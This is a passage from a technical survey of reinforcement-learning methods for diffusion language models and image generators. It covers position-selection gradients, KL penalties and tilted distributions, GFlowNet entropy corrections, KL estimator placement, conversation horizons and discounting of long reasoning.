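$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_t\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\text{tokens}_t)+\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\text{positions}_t)\big)\Big].$$

The usual rule of keeping the most confident tokens is deterministic, like an ODE sampler for a flow model, so it gives no usable probability for the second term. The method instead selects positions at random with weights $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the probability of the proposed token and $\tau$ is a temperature. With $\tau=0.5$ and two proposals with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, it keeps the first with probability $0.81/(0.81+0.36)=0.69$.

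The paper's small counterexample, mentioned earlier, shows that the token term can miss a logit's effect on the order in which positions are filled. A model fills two positions with a or b, and the reward is 1 if the first position gets a. Suppose the model writes a in the first position with probability 0.8 if it fills that position first, but 0.4 if it fills the second position first. The token in the second position has no effect on the reward, so the token gradient for its logit is zero. But that logit also sets the model's confidence at the second position, which affects the order. With the counterexample's selection rule and $\tau=0.5$, a model that gives one token a probability of 0.9 at the second position fills that position first 55% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.58. If that probability is 0.5 instead, the model fills the second position first 35% of the time, and its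 expected reward is 0.66.

In the example, using the same logits for both decisions also has a drawback, since the model can reach the better order only by lowering its confidence in a token. A rival method, DCoLT, avoids this by training a separate component to pick positions. That component has to learn from scratch, and the mask-aware paper reports that DCoLT took about 800 GPU hours to train on GSM8K, compared with 160 for the paper's own method. DCoLT scored 84.3% for 256-token replies and the mask-aware method scored 85.9%.

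The best evidence for the position term is a comparison of the full method with StepMerge, a path-based method that the mask-aware team reimplemented so that it differed only in lacking the term. Adding the term raised accuracy by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points in all 12 combinations of four benchmarks and three reply lengths. On GSM8K with 128 tokens, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.0%, while three runs of the full method differed by at most 0.2 points.

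The models in these tests finished one block of 32 positions before starting the next. When the sampler could fill the whole 256-token reply in any order, the advantage on GSM8K grew from 2.6 to 4.4 points, as one would expect if the term improves the order. But both methods scored much lower in that setting, at 63.1% and 58.7%.

### One action or a richer path?

ESPO merges all the steps into one action, while the mask-aware method adds a second decision to every step. Both methods try to maximize the expected reward of the finished text. With exact probabilities, Fisher's identity would give them the same expected gradient, but they approximate it differently.

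ESPO's ELBO bounds the text's probability under a random filling order. But ESPO samples with a rule that favors positions where the model is confident, and the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for that sampler. The mask-aware method follows the sampler's own path, but it also has an approximation error because it saves compute by merging the path's steps into 32 segments and evaluating only 12 of them.

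The mask-aware results also support part of ESPO's case. Their best version clips with GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole reply, and keeps separate ratios for tokens and positions. It scored 81.0% on GSM8K, compared with 79.5% when GRPO replaced GSPO. So the gradient can come from a path even when clipping is applied to the whole reply.

The ESPO paper rejects path-based training mainly because it takes too much compute. It estimates that, with 256 denoising steps and eight updates per batch, training on every step would take about 18 times as much compute as ESPO, while training on 12 merged segments would take only about 1.5 times as much. So although compute is a good reason to avoid training on the full path, it is a weak reason to avoid training on a sampled one.

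No experiment here compares the two methods on equal terms. The mask-aware paper lists higher scores for its method than for ESPO with Dream on GSM8K, MATH and Sudoku, but its ESPO figures are identical to those in the ESPO paper. ESPO has the better published results with LLaDA on Countdown.

The baselines vary a lot as well. ESPO's Countdown table takes its d1 results from an earlier paper. When Karimi Monsefi, Culver and colleagues (2026), in *DACA-GRPO*, reran d1's training method, it averaged 49.4% rather than 33.9%. They also reran GDPO, another method that uses the ELBO of the whole text. All the results below are for LLaDA, averaged over the same three reply lengths:

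| Method | Action | Countdown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| d1, published result | Token | 33.9 |
| d1, rerun by Karimi Monsefi and colleagues | Token | 49.4 |
| GDPO, rerun by Karimi Monsefi and colleagues | Whole text | 68.9 |
| Mask-aware method | Step, with positions | 70.6 |
| Kunde and colleagues, same advantage for all steps | Step, without positions | 72.5 |
| Kunde and colleagues, separate advantage for each step | Step, without positions | 77.4 |
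| ESPO | Whole text | 81.0 |

The two d1 results differ by more than 15 points and the two whole-text methods by 12, but ESPO and the best path-based method differ by less than four, so these scores don't show which framing is better. Sudoku scores are even harder to compare. SPG, a method based on likelihood bounds, averages 90.0% when the prompt contains three solved puzzles and 26.2% in a test without examples.

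The mask-aware paper reran SPG on GSM8K under matched conditions. With 128 tokens, SPG scored 78.5% and the mask-aware method scored 81.0%. With 256 tokens, the SPG rerun scored 83.9% and the mask-aware method scored 85.9%, but SPG's original paper reported a slightly higher 86.1%.

### Credit for individual steps

Most of these methods give every step or token the same advantage. Kunde and colleagues instead fill all the remaining blanks at once with the most likely tokens and use the reward of that completion as a baseline. The baseline depends only on the current state, so it doesn't bias a step's gradient. To save compute, they train only on the steps where the model is least certain, so the gradient omits the other steps' contributions. On Sudoku, the model learned faster from these steps than from evenly spaced or random ones. Giving each step its own advantage helped on Countdown but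 lowered the GSM8K score for 128-token replies from 77.5% to 73.5%.

DiSPO, the method in *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compares completions of the same partly blank text. During generation, it saves the network's predictions at a chosen step. It later draws two complete fillings from those predictions, scores both with the usual reward, and trains the network only on the newly filled tokens. It also continues the normal training on the finished reply.

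Besides giving finer credit, these completions add a second objective, because they draw all the remaining tokens independently, unlike the real sampler. In the color example, let the reward be 1 for matching colors and $q$ the probability of red when everything is blank. The real sampler always gets a reward of 1 if it fills one blank at a time. With independent draws, the expected reward is $q^3+(1-q)^3$, which is only 0.25 at $q=0.5$ and rises to 1 if the model always picks the same color. DiSPO's extra objective would therefore reduce variety without improving the real reward. The problem shrinks as fewer blanks remain, which may help explain why choosing late steps gave a Sudoku score of 23.3% and choosing early ones gave 19.4%.

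With the same number of full generations and updates, adding DiSPO to d1's method raised the Countdown score from 33.9% to 53.9% and the Sudoku score from 14.1% to 31.4%. The d1 figures are again the originally published ones, and the Countdown gain shrinks to 4.5 points when measured against the rerun's 49.4%. Adding DiSPO to SPG raised Countdown only from 67.2% to 68.5%, but Sudoku from 26.2% to 43.5%. The DiSPO implementation ran at about 0.4 times the baseline's speed, but it still beat d1's method on Sudoku in the same training time.

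DACA-GRPO gives more weight to the steps that most influenced the rest of the reply. For each step, it measures the rise in the average log-probability of the final tokens at the positions still blank. In the color example, the first token raises the probability of each of the other two from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.69 in average log-probability, and the next token adds nothing. Tokens from steps with above-average gains get an advantage that is larger in magnitude, whether positive or negative. The score doesn't measure whether a step helped, and because it depends on the final text, it can bias the gradient, unlike a baseline.

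Karimi Monsefi and colleagues compared the results of adding these scores with their own reruns of the original methods, which makes the comparison fairer. Adding the scores to d1's method raised the Countdown average from 49.4% to 55.5%. Adding them to wd1 raised the share of correct Sudoku cells by 26 to 36 points, depending on reply length. Adding them to GDPO lowered the Countdown result from 62.5% to 60.1% for the shortest replies.

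DACA-GRPO's second component adds another estimate to the mean-field one. It blanks a quarter of the reply at a time, and the network predicts the blanked tokens with the rest visible. For d1's method, the component averages the two log-probabilities of each token, and for wd1 it adds the new estimate to the loss as a separate term. The new estimate can err in the opposite direction from the mean-field one. If the other two colors are visible for each prediction, it gives "red red red" a probability of 1 instead of 0.5. DACA-GRPO omits this component on Sudoku and Countdown, where the visible tokens would nearly reveal the answer. The component helped on longer tasks. With d1's method and 512 tokens, the score on the programming benchmark HumanEval rose from 35.4% to 40.6%.

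### Learning only the order

The policy can also consist only of choosing which position to fill. *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (Hong, An and colleagues, 2025) freezes the text model and uses RL to train a separate network that picks the next blank. The tokens sampled by the frozen model are then part of the environment, as in PONDER's image generation. On Sudoku, the learned order improved accuracy by 20.1% over a random order and by 11.2% over filling the position with the highest model confidence first.

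RL isn't always necessary for learning the order in which to fill positions. In *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion*, Mohamud, Hasan and colleagues (2026) train a small network on finished examples to prefer positions where the frozen model is likely to be right. In their Sudoku test, the same frozen model solved 7.3% of puzzles in a random order and 18.7% when it filled the most confident position first. It solved 91.5% with a rule based on the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and 93.8% with the learned order.

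The frozen model solved 100% of the puzzles when the order was chosen with access to the solution. Its token predictions were therefore good enough given the right order, and nearly all of the difference in accuracy came from the choice of positions. The effect was much smaller on a set of logic problems, where the learned order scored 89.0% and a random one 87.2%.

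## What do KL penalties and entropy bonuses hold in place?

A KL penalty compares the probabilities of finished outputs in the one-step framing, but those of every token or denoising step in the multi-step framing. The multi-step penalty can therefore rise even when the outputs stay the same.

### The optimum over finished outputs

For a fixed prompt, let $p(x)$ be the probability of output $x$ under the model in training. The one-step objective is the expected reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$, and its maximum is

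$$p^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

To prove this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r(x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}+\beta\log Z$, and substitute it into the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $p$, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $p=p^*$. Researchers call $p^*$ the tilted distribution. (It has the form of Bayes' rule, with $p_{\text{ref}}$ as the prior.)

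The tilt multiplies each output's reference probability by a weight, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and have weights of 3 and 1, the optimum produces them 75% and 25% of the time. Halving $\beta$ squares the weights, and the split becomes 90/10.

Under a KL penalty, an output that the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) see this as a main reason for the penalty in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*. As the penalty weight $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the best output that the reference model can produce. When $\beta$ is exactly zero, training can move beyond the reference model's range, where a reward model trained on similar data is unreliable.

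### Penalties on paths

In the multi-step framing, the penalties for the individual steps add up to a divergence between distributions over paths. It splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tau)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tau\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first part is the one-step penalty, which depends only on the outputs. The second part compares the paths that the two models take to the same output. This second part is never negative, so the path penalty is at least as large as the output penalty. For a token decoder it is zero, because each reply has only one path. For a diffusion sampler it is generally positive. Suppose the reference model reaches its only output by two paths equally often, and the fine-tuned model always takes the first. The output penalty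 is zero, but the path penalty is $\log 2\approx0.69$.

This extra penalty need not change the optimum. If training can adjust every random choice, the same algebra applied to paths gives $p^*(\tau)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{r(x(\tau))/\beta}$. The exponential factor is the same for every path to a given output, so the path probabilities add up to the tilted probability of that output. Their relative shares stay as they were in the reference model, which makes the extra part of the penalty zero. Uehara and colleagues prove this for diffusion models in their tutorial. Their proof lets each step take any distribution, but real samplers use normal steps with a preset noise level, which can match the optimum only in the limit of small steps.

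The proof also treats the draw of the starting noise as the first action. In practice, trainers usually leave that draw fixed, which changes the optimum.

### Why good starting noise loses its advantage

Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, analyzed what happens when the distribution of the starting noise $z$ stays fixed. Training can then tilt only the outputs that follow each $z$, separately for each one:

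$$p^*(x\mid z)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid z)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z(z)},\qquad Z(z)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(x)/\beta}\mid z\big].$$

The divisor $Z(z)$ is large for noise that tends to lead to good outputs, which cancels some of the advantage those outputs should have. Suppose two starting noises are equally likely and each always leads to its own output, with weights of 3 and 1. The target is again 75/25. But $Z(z)$ is also 3 for the first noise and 1 for the second, so dividing makes the weights equal and the path-penalized optimum stays at 50/50. Moving either noise to the other output would incur an infinite penalty, since that move has zero probability under the reference model.

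An ODE sampler is such a case because its starting noise determines the image. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a noiseless sampler with this penalty has no effect.

Random steps reduce the bias. If each starting noise leads to its own output 80% of the time and to the other output 20% of the time, the optimum produces the better output 67.6% of the time. With a 60/40 split, this rises to 74.2%. The optimum reaches the full 75% only when the starting noise has no influence on the output.

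In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) found the same kind of shortfall in reward guidance, which steers a sampler during generation without retraining it. For normally distributed data and a quadratic reward, samplers that retain some of the starting noise move the mean too little towards high reward and leave too much variance.

### A sampler that forgets its starting noise

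Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune with a noise level that makes the output independent of the starting noise:

$$\sigma_t=\sqrt{\frac{2t}{1-t}}.$$

This "memoryless" schedule is infinite at the start ($t=1$) and falls to zero at the end, so the early steps erase the starting noise. $Z(z)$ is then the same for every $z$, and the optimum over paths produces the tilted distribution. DDPM, the standard random sampler for diffusion models, already uses this schedule in the limit of small steps.

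The memoryless schedule also keeps the ODE and SDE samplers in agreement, which ordinary reward training doesn't guarantee. At the optimum under this schedule, the fine-tuned model keeps the reference model's paths to each output, and these paths amount to the output with independent noise added. The fine-tuned network is therefore a correct flow model for the tilted distribution, and users can sample from it with or without random steps. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that no other schedule in this family lets users switch freely between the two samplers.

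Flow-GRPO's schedule has the same shape but multiplies $\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ by $a=0.7$ instead of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so each step adds about a quarter as much noise variance. In the simple case where the data are single numbers with a standard normal distribution, Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas give a correlation between the state at $t=0.9$ and the finished output of 0.11 with the memoryless schedule and 0.58 with Flow-GRPO's. Flow-GRPO's penalized runs are therefore likely to have some starting-noise bias, although nobody seems to have measured it in images.

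Large values of $a$ ruined the images in the Flow-GRPO experiments, so raising it is not an easy fix. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) describes how trainers have to cap the noise near the start and use smaller steps to stay accurate.

Adjoint Matching itself is an algorithm for reaching the optimum when the reward is differentiable. Under the memoryless schedule, the path penalty for changing the velocity from $v_{\text{ref}}$ to $v_\theta$ is

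$$\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^1\frac{1-t}{t}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2\,dt\right],$$

with the same weight $(1-t)/t$ that turns the denoising error into the ELBO. Each training round has three steps:

1. Sample paths from the current model with the memoryless schedule.
2. Compute the gradient of $r/\beta$ at the finished image and carry it back along the path through the frozen reference model. Call the result at time $t$ $g_t$.
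3. Train the network by regression so that its change in velocity, $v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}$, matches $-\frac{t}{1-t}\,g_t$.

The minus sign is there because the sampler moves against the velocity. Carrying the gradient back through the frozen model leaves out some terms of the exact gradient. Those terms average to zero at the optimum, so the method has the same solution, but its updates before that point differ from the exact gradient. In a one-dimensional demonstration, training with the memoryless schedule reproduced the tilted distribution, while training with constant noise did not.

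In some models, the output should depend on the starting sample. A Schrödinger bridge model, for example, turns samples from one dataset into samples resembling another. *Tilted Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (2026) shows that adding a reward to such a model does not generally give the tilted output distribution.

### Training the starting distribution

The other remedy is to make the starting noise part of the policy. In their paper on entropy-regularized control, Uehara and colleagues train both the denoising steps and the distribution $\nu(z)$ of the starting noise, with a penalty for moving $\nu$ away from the original $\nu_0$. The optimal starting distribution is

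$$\nu^*(z)\propto\nu_0(z)\,Z(z).$$

The factor $Z(z)$ cancels the divisor that caused the bias. In the example, the first noise has $Z(z)=3$ and the second has $Z(z)=1$, so the sampler should start from the first noise 75% of the time. The outputs then have the intended 75/25 split, even though each noise still leads to the same output.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that this only moves the difficulty to a second model, which the trainer now needs to produce the tilted noise. But with a deterministic sampler, the starting noise is the only randomness to tilt. *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026) starts with a fixed generator and a reward-tilted distribution over its input noise. Each noise sample determines one output, so exact samples from this distribution would give outputs that follow the tilted output distribution exactly.

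### How an entropy bonus counts paths

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for keeping its choices random and needs no reference model. It causes a different problem when some objects have more paths than others.

Researchers met this problem in generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build objects such as molecules piece by piece. The aim is to sample each object with probability proportional to a positive reward $R(x)$, so that good objects are common but varied. A natural attempt is to give $\log R(x)$ at the end and add the entropy of each choice with a coefficient of 1. Along a path, the entropies add up on average to $-\log p(\tau)$, so the objective is

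$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log R(x(\tau))-\log p(\tau)\big].$$

Its optimum gives each path a probability proportional to the reward $R(x)$ of the object $x$ it builds. An object with $n(x)$ paths therefore appears with probability proportional to $n(x)R(x)$. If two objects have equal rewards but one has three paths and the other has one, they appear in a 75/25 split instead of 50/50. When a model can add a graph's edges in any order, a five-edge graph has 120 paths and appears 20 times as often as a three-edge graph with 6 paths and the same reward.

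This result is another case of the tilted distribution, because an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model makes every complete path equally likely. Under that reference model, an object with three paths is already three times as likely as an object with one. Token decoders avoid this problem, as do masked diffusion models with a fixed reply length and no restriction on order, because every text has the same number of paths.

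Earlier work had concluded that entropy-regularized RL could train GFlowNets correctly only when every object had a single path. Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, showed that extra rewards remove the restriction. They fix a backward policy $P_B(s\mid s')$, which gives the probability of each way to take an object apart, and add $\log P_B(s\mid s')$ to the reward for every step from $s$ to $s'$. The optimal path probability is then

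$$p^*(\tau)\propto R(x)\prod_t P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t).$$

The backward probabilities of an object's paths sum to 1, so the object's total probability is proportional to $R(x)$ however many paths it has. In the example, if the backward policy gives each of the three paths a probability of $\tfrac13$, each receives an extra reward of $\log\tfrac13\approx-1.10$. The three paths together then have the same weight as the other object's single path, which restores the 50/50 split.

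The correction depends on the entropy coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.5 and the same backward rewards, each of the three paths has weight $(\tfrac13)^2=\tfrac19$, and the split becomes 25/75. Multiplying the backward rewards by the coefficient fixes this, but the model then samples in proportion to $R(x)^2$.

Tiapkin and colleagues also prove that a policy's shortfall from the best possible value equals its path divergence from the ideal policy. Because the path divergence is at least as large as the output divergence, a nearly optimal policy must sample objects in nearly the right proportions.

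Munchausen DQN is an RL algorithm that learns the value of each action. Trained on the corrected rewards, it converged faster than three standard GFlowNet methods on two- and four-dimensional grids when every method used a fixed uniform backward policy. On a molecule task, it found more distinct high-reward molecules than any of the three. When the standard methods could also learn their backward policies, one of them sometimes did better than Munchausen DQN on the grids. The correction therefore makes ordinary RL competitive with these methods but not clearly better.

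Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) applied the correction to PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*. PPO had failed in the original GFlowNet paper of 2021, and they attribute the failure to missing backward rewards and entropy regularization. Without either, the objective favors the single highest-reward object over a varied sample. Tiapkin and colleagues instead describe the 2021 experiment as PPO with an entropy coefficient below 1, but that objective would also have the wrong optimum.

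Reusing a batch for several PPO updates creates another error. The entropy bonus depends on the current policy, while PPO keeps using advantages $A_{\text{old}}$ computed for the old one. At each state, the correct objective (before clipping) is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_{\text{old}}(s,a)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The derivation fixes the coefficient of this KL term at 1, so the term isn't an optional stabilizer. When Zykova-Myzina and colleagues left it out, performance worsened with more passes over each batch. With the term included, PPO outperformed the standard GFlowNet methods on a range of benchmarks.

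### KL in the loss or in the reward?

For a token decoder, the path and output penalties are equal, but a training program can still compute the wrong gradient. Let $d=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ for a sampled reply $y$, as before, and let $k$ be any of the KL estimates from ESPO's comparison. The gradient of the expected estimate has two terms:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}\big[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

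The first term comes from the change in the estimate for a given reply, and the second from the change in how often the model writes that reply. Differentiating the estimate as part of the loss gives only the first term, while subtracting it from the reward gives only the second.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, applied this to the common estimates. For $k_1=d$, the first term averages to zero, so the second is the entire gradient. Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward therefore penalizes the intended divergence, while putting it in the loss adds only noise. GRPO puts $k_3=e^{-d}-1+d$ in the loss, which gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Both divergences are zero when the model equals the reference model, but they have different optima once a reward is added.

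Take two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model, with $\beta=1$. If their weights are 3 and 1, the intended penalty gives 75/25 and the reversed one gives 72/28. If the weights are 100 and 1, the intended penalty gives 99/1 and the reversed one gives 90/10. The reversed divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for an output that the reference model produces approaches zero, so it keeps more probability on low-weight outputs.

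Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with all four combinations of KL estimator ($k_1$ or $k_3$) and placement (in the reward or in the loss). The table shows which divergence each combination reduces on average when the whole reply is one action.

| Estimate and placement | Divergence reduced | Training |
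|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as intended | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | None | Unstable in several runs |
| $k_3$ in the reward | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ | Partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ in the loss | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ | Stable |

Putting $k_3$ in the reward is so harmful because it can penalize tokens that the current model already underweights. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 but the current model gives it only 0.01. Then $k_1$ is −3.9, and subtracting it gives the token a bonus that helps raise its probability back toward 0.5. But $k_3$ is 45, so subtracting it penalizes the token heavily and pushes its probability down further.

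The estimate $k_2=\tfrac12d^2$ gives the intended gradient when it is in the loss and $d$ covers the whole reply, which fits its success with ESPO. Most programs instead sum a separate loss for each token, which omits each token's effect on later penalties. Suppose the model matches the reference model on the first token, choosing A or B with equal probability. After A it still matches, but after B the divergence at the next token is 0.4. The expected total divergence is 0.2, and writing A more often would lower it. The true gradient on the logit for A is −0.1, but the summed token losses give zero. A penalty in the reward includes this effect, because the first token's update also counts the penalties on later tokens.

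How much this matters in practice depends on how far the model moves. Tang and Munos first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems, where it stayed close to the reference model. Using the correct gradient and putting $k_3$ in the loss gave similar rewards at the same divergence. They then trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with the KL divergence as the whole objective. Putting $k_3$ in the loss did little to reduce the divergence. The correct gradient for individual tokens reduced it, and the gradient for the whole sequence reduced it faster.

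Shah and colleagues found larger differences in ordinary reward training. At $\beta=0.05$, $k_1$ in the reward beat $k_3$ in the loss by a relative average of 6% on maths tests and 19% on science tests for the Qwen model, and by 16% and 4% for the Llama model. Both methods used the same $\beta$, but that doesn't mean their penalties were equally strong. Lower values of $\beta$ improved both methods' results, so some of the gap may be because $k_3$ in the loss was the stronger constraint. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing rewards at equal divergence.

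Putting $k_1$ in the reward still makes sense, because it optimizes the stated objective and needs no extra computation. It also works better with GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A penalty in the loss isn't divided, so it is relatively weaker for prompts whose rewards vary little. Subtracting the penalty from the reward before the division keeps the balance between reward and penalty the same for every prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, gives the same advice and reports that nearly every GRPO implementation still has $k_3$ in the loss.

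These gradient results assume that the samples come from the current model. With samples from an older model, none of the four combinations gives exactly the right gradient. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown with samples up to 20 updates old, training was unstable without a penalty, but either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss stabilized it.

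## Where should the episode end, and what belongs in the state?

If an episode ends with a reply, any trouble the reply later causes the user can't affect the update. Within the episode, a discount gives later rewards less weight. The choice of state determines what information the model has when it acts.

### One reply or a whole conversation

Suppose a user's request for code has two equally likely meanings, and the episode ends with the model's first reply. If the model writes code at once, the code is right half the time, so the expected reward is 0.5. If the model asks which meaning the user intended, the reply contains no code and earns 0. Training on such episodes therefore teaches the model to guess.

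If the episode includes one more exchange and the reward depends on the final code, the model can recover from a wrong guess. Its first guess is right half the time. When it is wrong, the user explains and the model fixes the code 60% of the time, so the expected reward for guessing is $0.5+0.5\times0.6=0.8$. Asking a question first is better if it leads to correct code 90% of the time.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with this longer horizon. It scores each reply by the expected reward of the conversation that follows. It estimates this reward by having a second language model play a user with a hidden goal and continue the conversation for up to $w$ more turns. The conversation's reward combines the quality of the final result with a judge model's rating of how engaging the exchange was, minus a penalty for length. Each action is still a single reply, so PPO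 and DPO work as usual.

The best-known results are average gains of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity for Llama-3.1-8B. These are relative gains over the same model without this training, which was usually given a prompt encouraging it to ask questions. In absolute terms, the share of maths problems solved rose from 12.5% to 16.5% and the share of code passing its tests from 11% to 13%. The baselines had no training on single-reply rewards, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the horizon.

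In an ablation on document writing, Wu and colleagues kept the same reward components but scored either the immediate reply ($w=0$) or conversations with one, two or three further turns. The longer windows produced documents closer to the target, used fewer tokens and made the conversations more interactive. They settled on $w=2$ to limit the computation needed for simulation. In one coding example, a judge of immediate helpfulness preferred a direct but wrong answer to a clarifying question, while the reward with $w=2$ or $w=3$ strongly favored the question.

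The longer horizon also made the model less likely to answer clear questions directly. On a separate test, the share it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%, while the share of ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification rose from 16% to 53%. In a study with 201 people, users still finished their documents 10.4% faster with the trained model than with the original. Testing with real users matters because the training reward came from a simulated user, and a model can learn habits that suit the simulator better than real people.

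### Discounting long answers

Even a mild discount has a large effect over long reasoning. At $\gamma=0.9999$ per token, a correct answer of 300 tokens gets a discounted reward of 0.97, and one of 300,000 tokens gets about $10^{-13}$. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models use $\gamma=1$, which gives both answers the same reward. The objective then favors longer reasoning whenever it raises the chance of success even slightly.

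A trainer can apply the discount in two ways. The first multiplies the whole reply's reward $R$ by $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the reply's length. This is an ordinary length-dependent reward, which works even in the one-step framing and gives every token the same credit. The second discounts separately for each token, so that token $t$ receives $\gamma^{T-t}R$. In the 300,000-token answer, the last token then gets the full reward and the first gets about $10^{-13}$ of it, so training would barely reinforce a good choice of approach at the start.

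*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a problem of this kind. With a lower discount factor for the correctness reward, the model switched approaches more often and quickly gave up on those that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. A low factor worked well for the repetition penalty, which falls close to the tokens at fault. The paper therefore gives each type of reward its own discount factor.

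The usual worry about discounting is that it trades accuracy for brevity. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, show that it need not. Let $p$ be a policy's probability of success and $L$ the average length of its successful answers. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the expected discounted reward is approximately

$$J_\gamma\approx p\,\big[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\big].$$

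For any finite set of policies, there is provably a threshold below 1 such that, for any discount factor above it, the best policy under discounting is the shortest of the most accurate ones. Above that threshold, length only breaks ties between equally accurate policies.

How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the problem. Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time with 300 tokens and another 90% of the time with 3,000. At $\gamma=0.9999$ the first earns 0.78 and the second 0.67, so discounting favors the less accurate policy. The preference reverses once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.99996. The theorem also applies better to a deployed model that always picks its most likely token than to the model in training, because the training model's probabilities vary continuously and small changes to them can always trade a little accuracy for a slightly shorter response.

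Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the correctness reward and counted only reasoning tokens, so the model had no incentive to shorten its final answer or skip the required format. With GRPO, discounted training made replies substantially shorter on GSM8K, MATH and other maths benchmarks while matching the accuracy of undiscounted training. They sampled more replies per prompt in the discounted runs to keep total tokens comparable, so the method saves tokens when people use the model rather than during training.

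Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 does little to weaken the pressure for brevity on easy prompts, unless the trainer drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose all four replies to a prompt are correct, with lengths of 300, 400, 500 and 600 tokens. Without a discount, their advantages are zero. At $\gamma=0.9999$ the rewards differ by less than 0.03, but after the division the shortest reply has an advantage of about 1.3 and the longest about −1.3. At $\gamma=0.999999$ these advantages barely change.

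A hard cutoff is another way to limit length. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives no reward to any reply over a token limit and tightens the limit over successive rounds. Length doesn't affect the reward for replies within the limit. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) suggests training with several discount rates and pairing each with an instruction, from "Work as quickly as possible" to "Take as much time as needed".

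### Discounting denoising steps

When every image generation path has the same number of denoising steps, a discount can only change how strongly the reward influences each step; it can't make generation shorter. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a discount this way in its method, DAV, which alternates between searching for high-reward paths and training the model to imitate them.

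The discount acts in the search. At each step, DAV draws several candidates for the next state, predicts the finished image from each, and favors candidates with a high predicted reward $\hat r$. With $t$ steps left, a candidate's weight is proportional to

$$\exp\big(\gamma^{t-1}\,\hat r/\alpha\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how closely the search follows the current model. (Candidates come from the model itself here; a search that uses the reward's gradient needs a further correction.) Suppose one candidate's predicted reward is higher than another's by $3\alpha$. At the last step, its weight is 20 times as large. With $\gamma=0.9$ and 41 steps left, it is only 1.05 times as large. The model therefore chooses the early states almost as it would without a reward, and the reward takes over gradually. Confining randomness to a window of steps, as MixGRPO does, makes a sharper cut.

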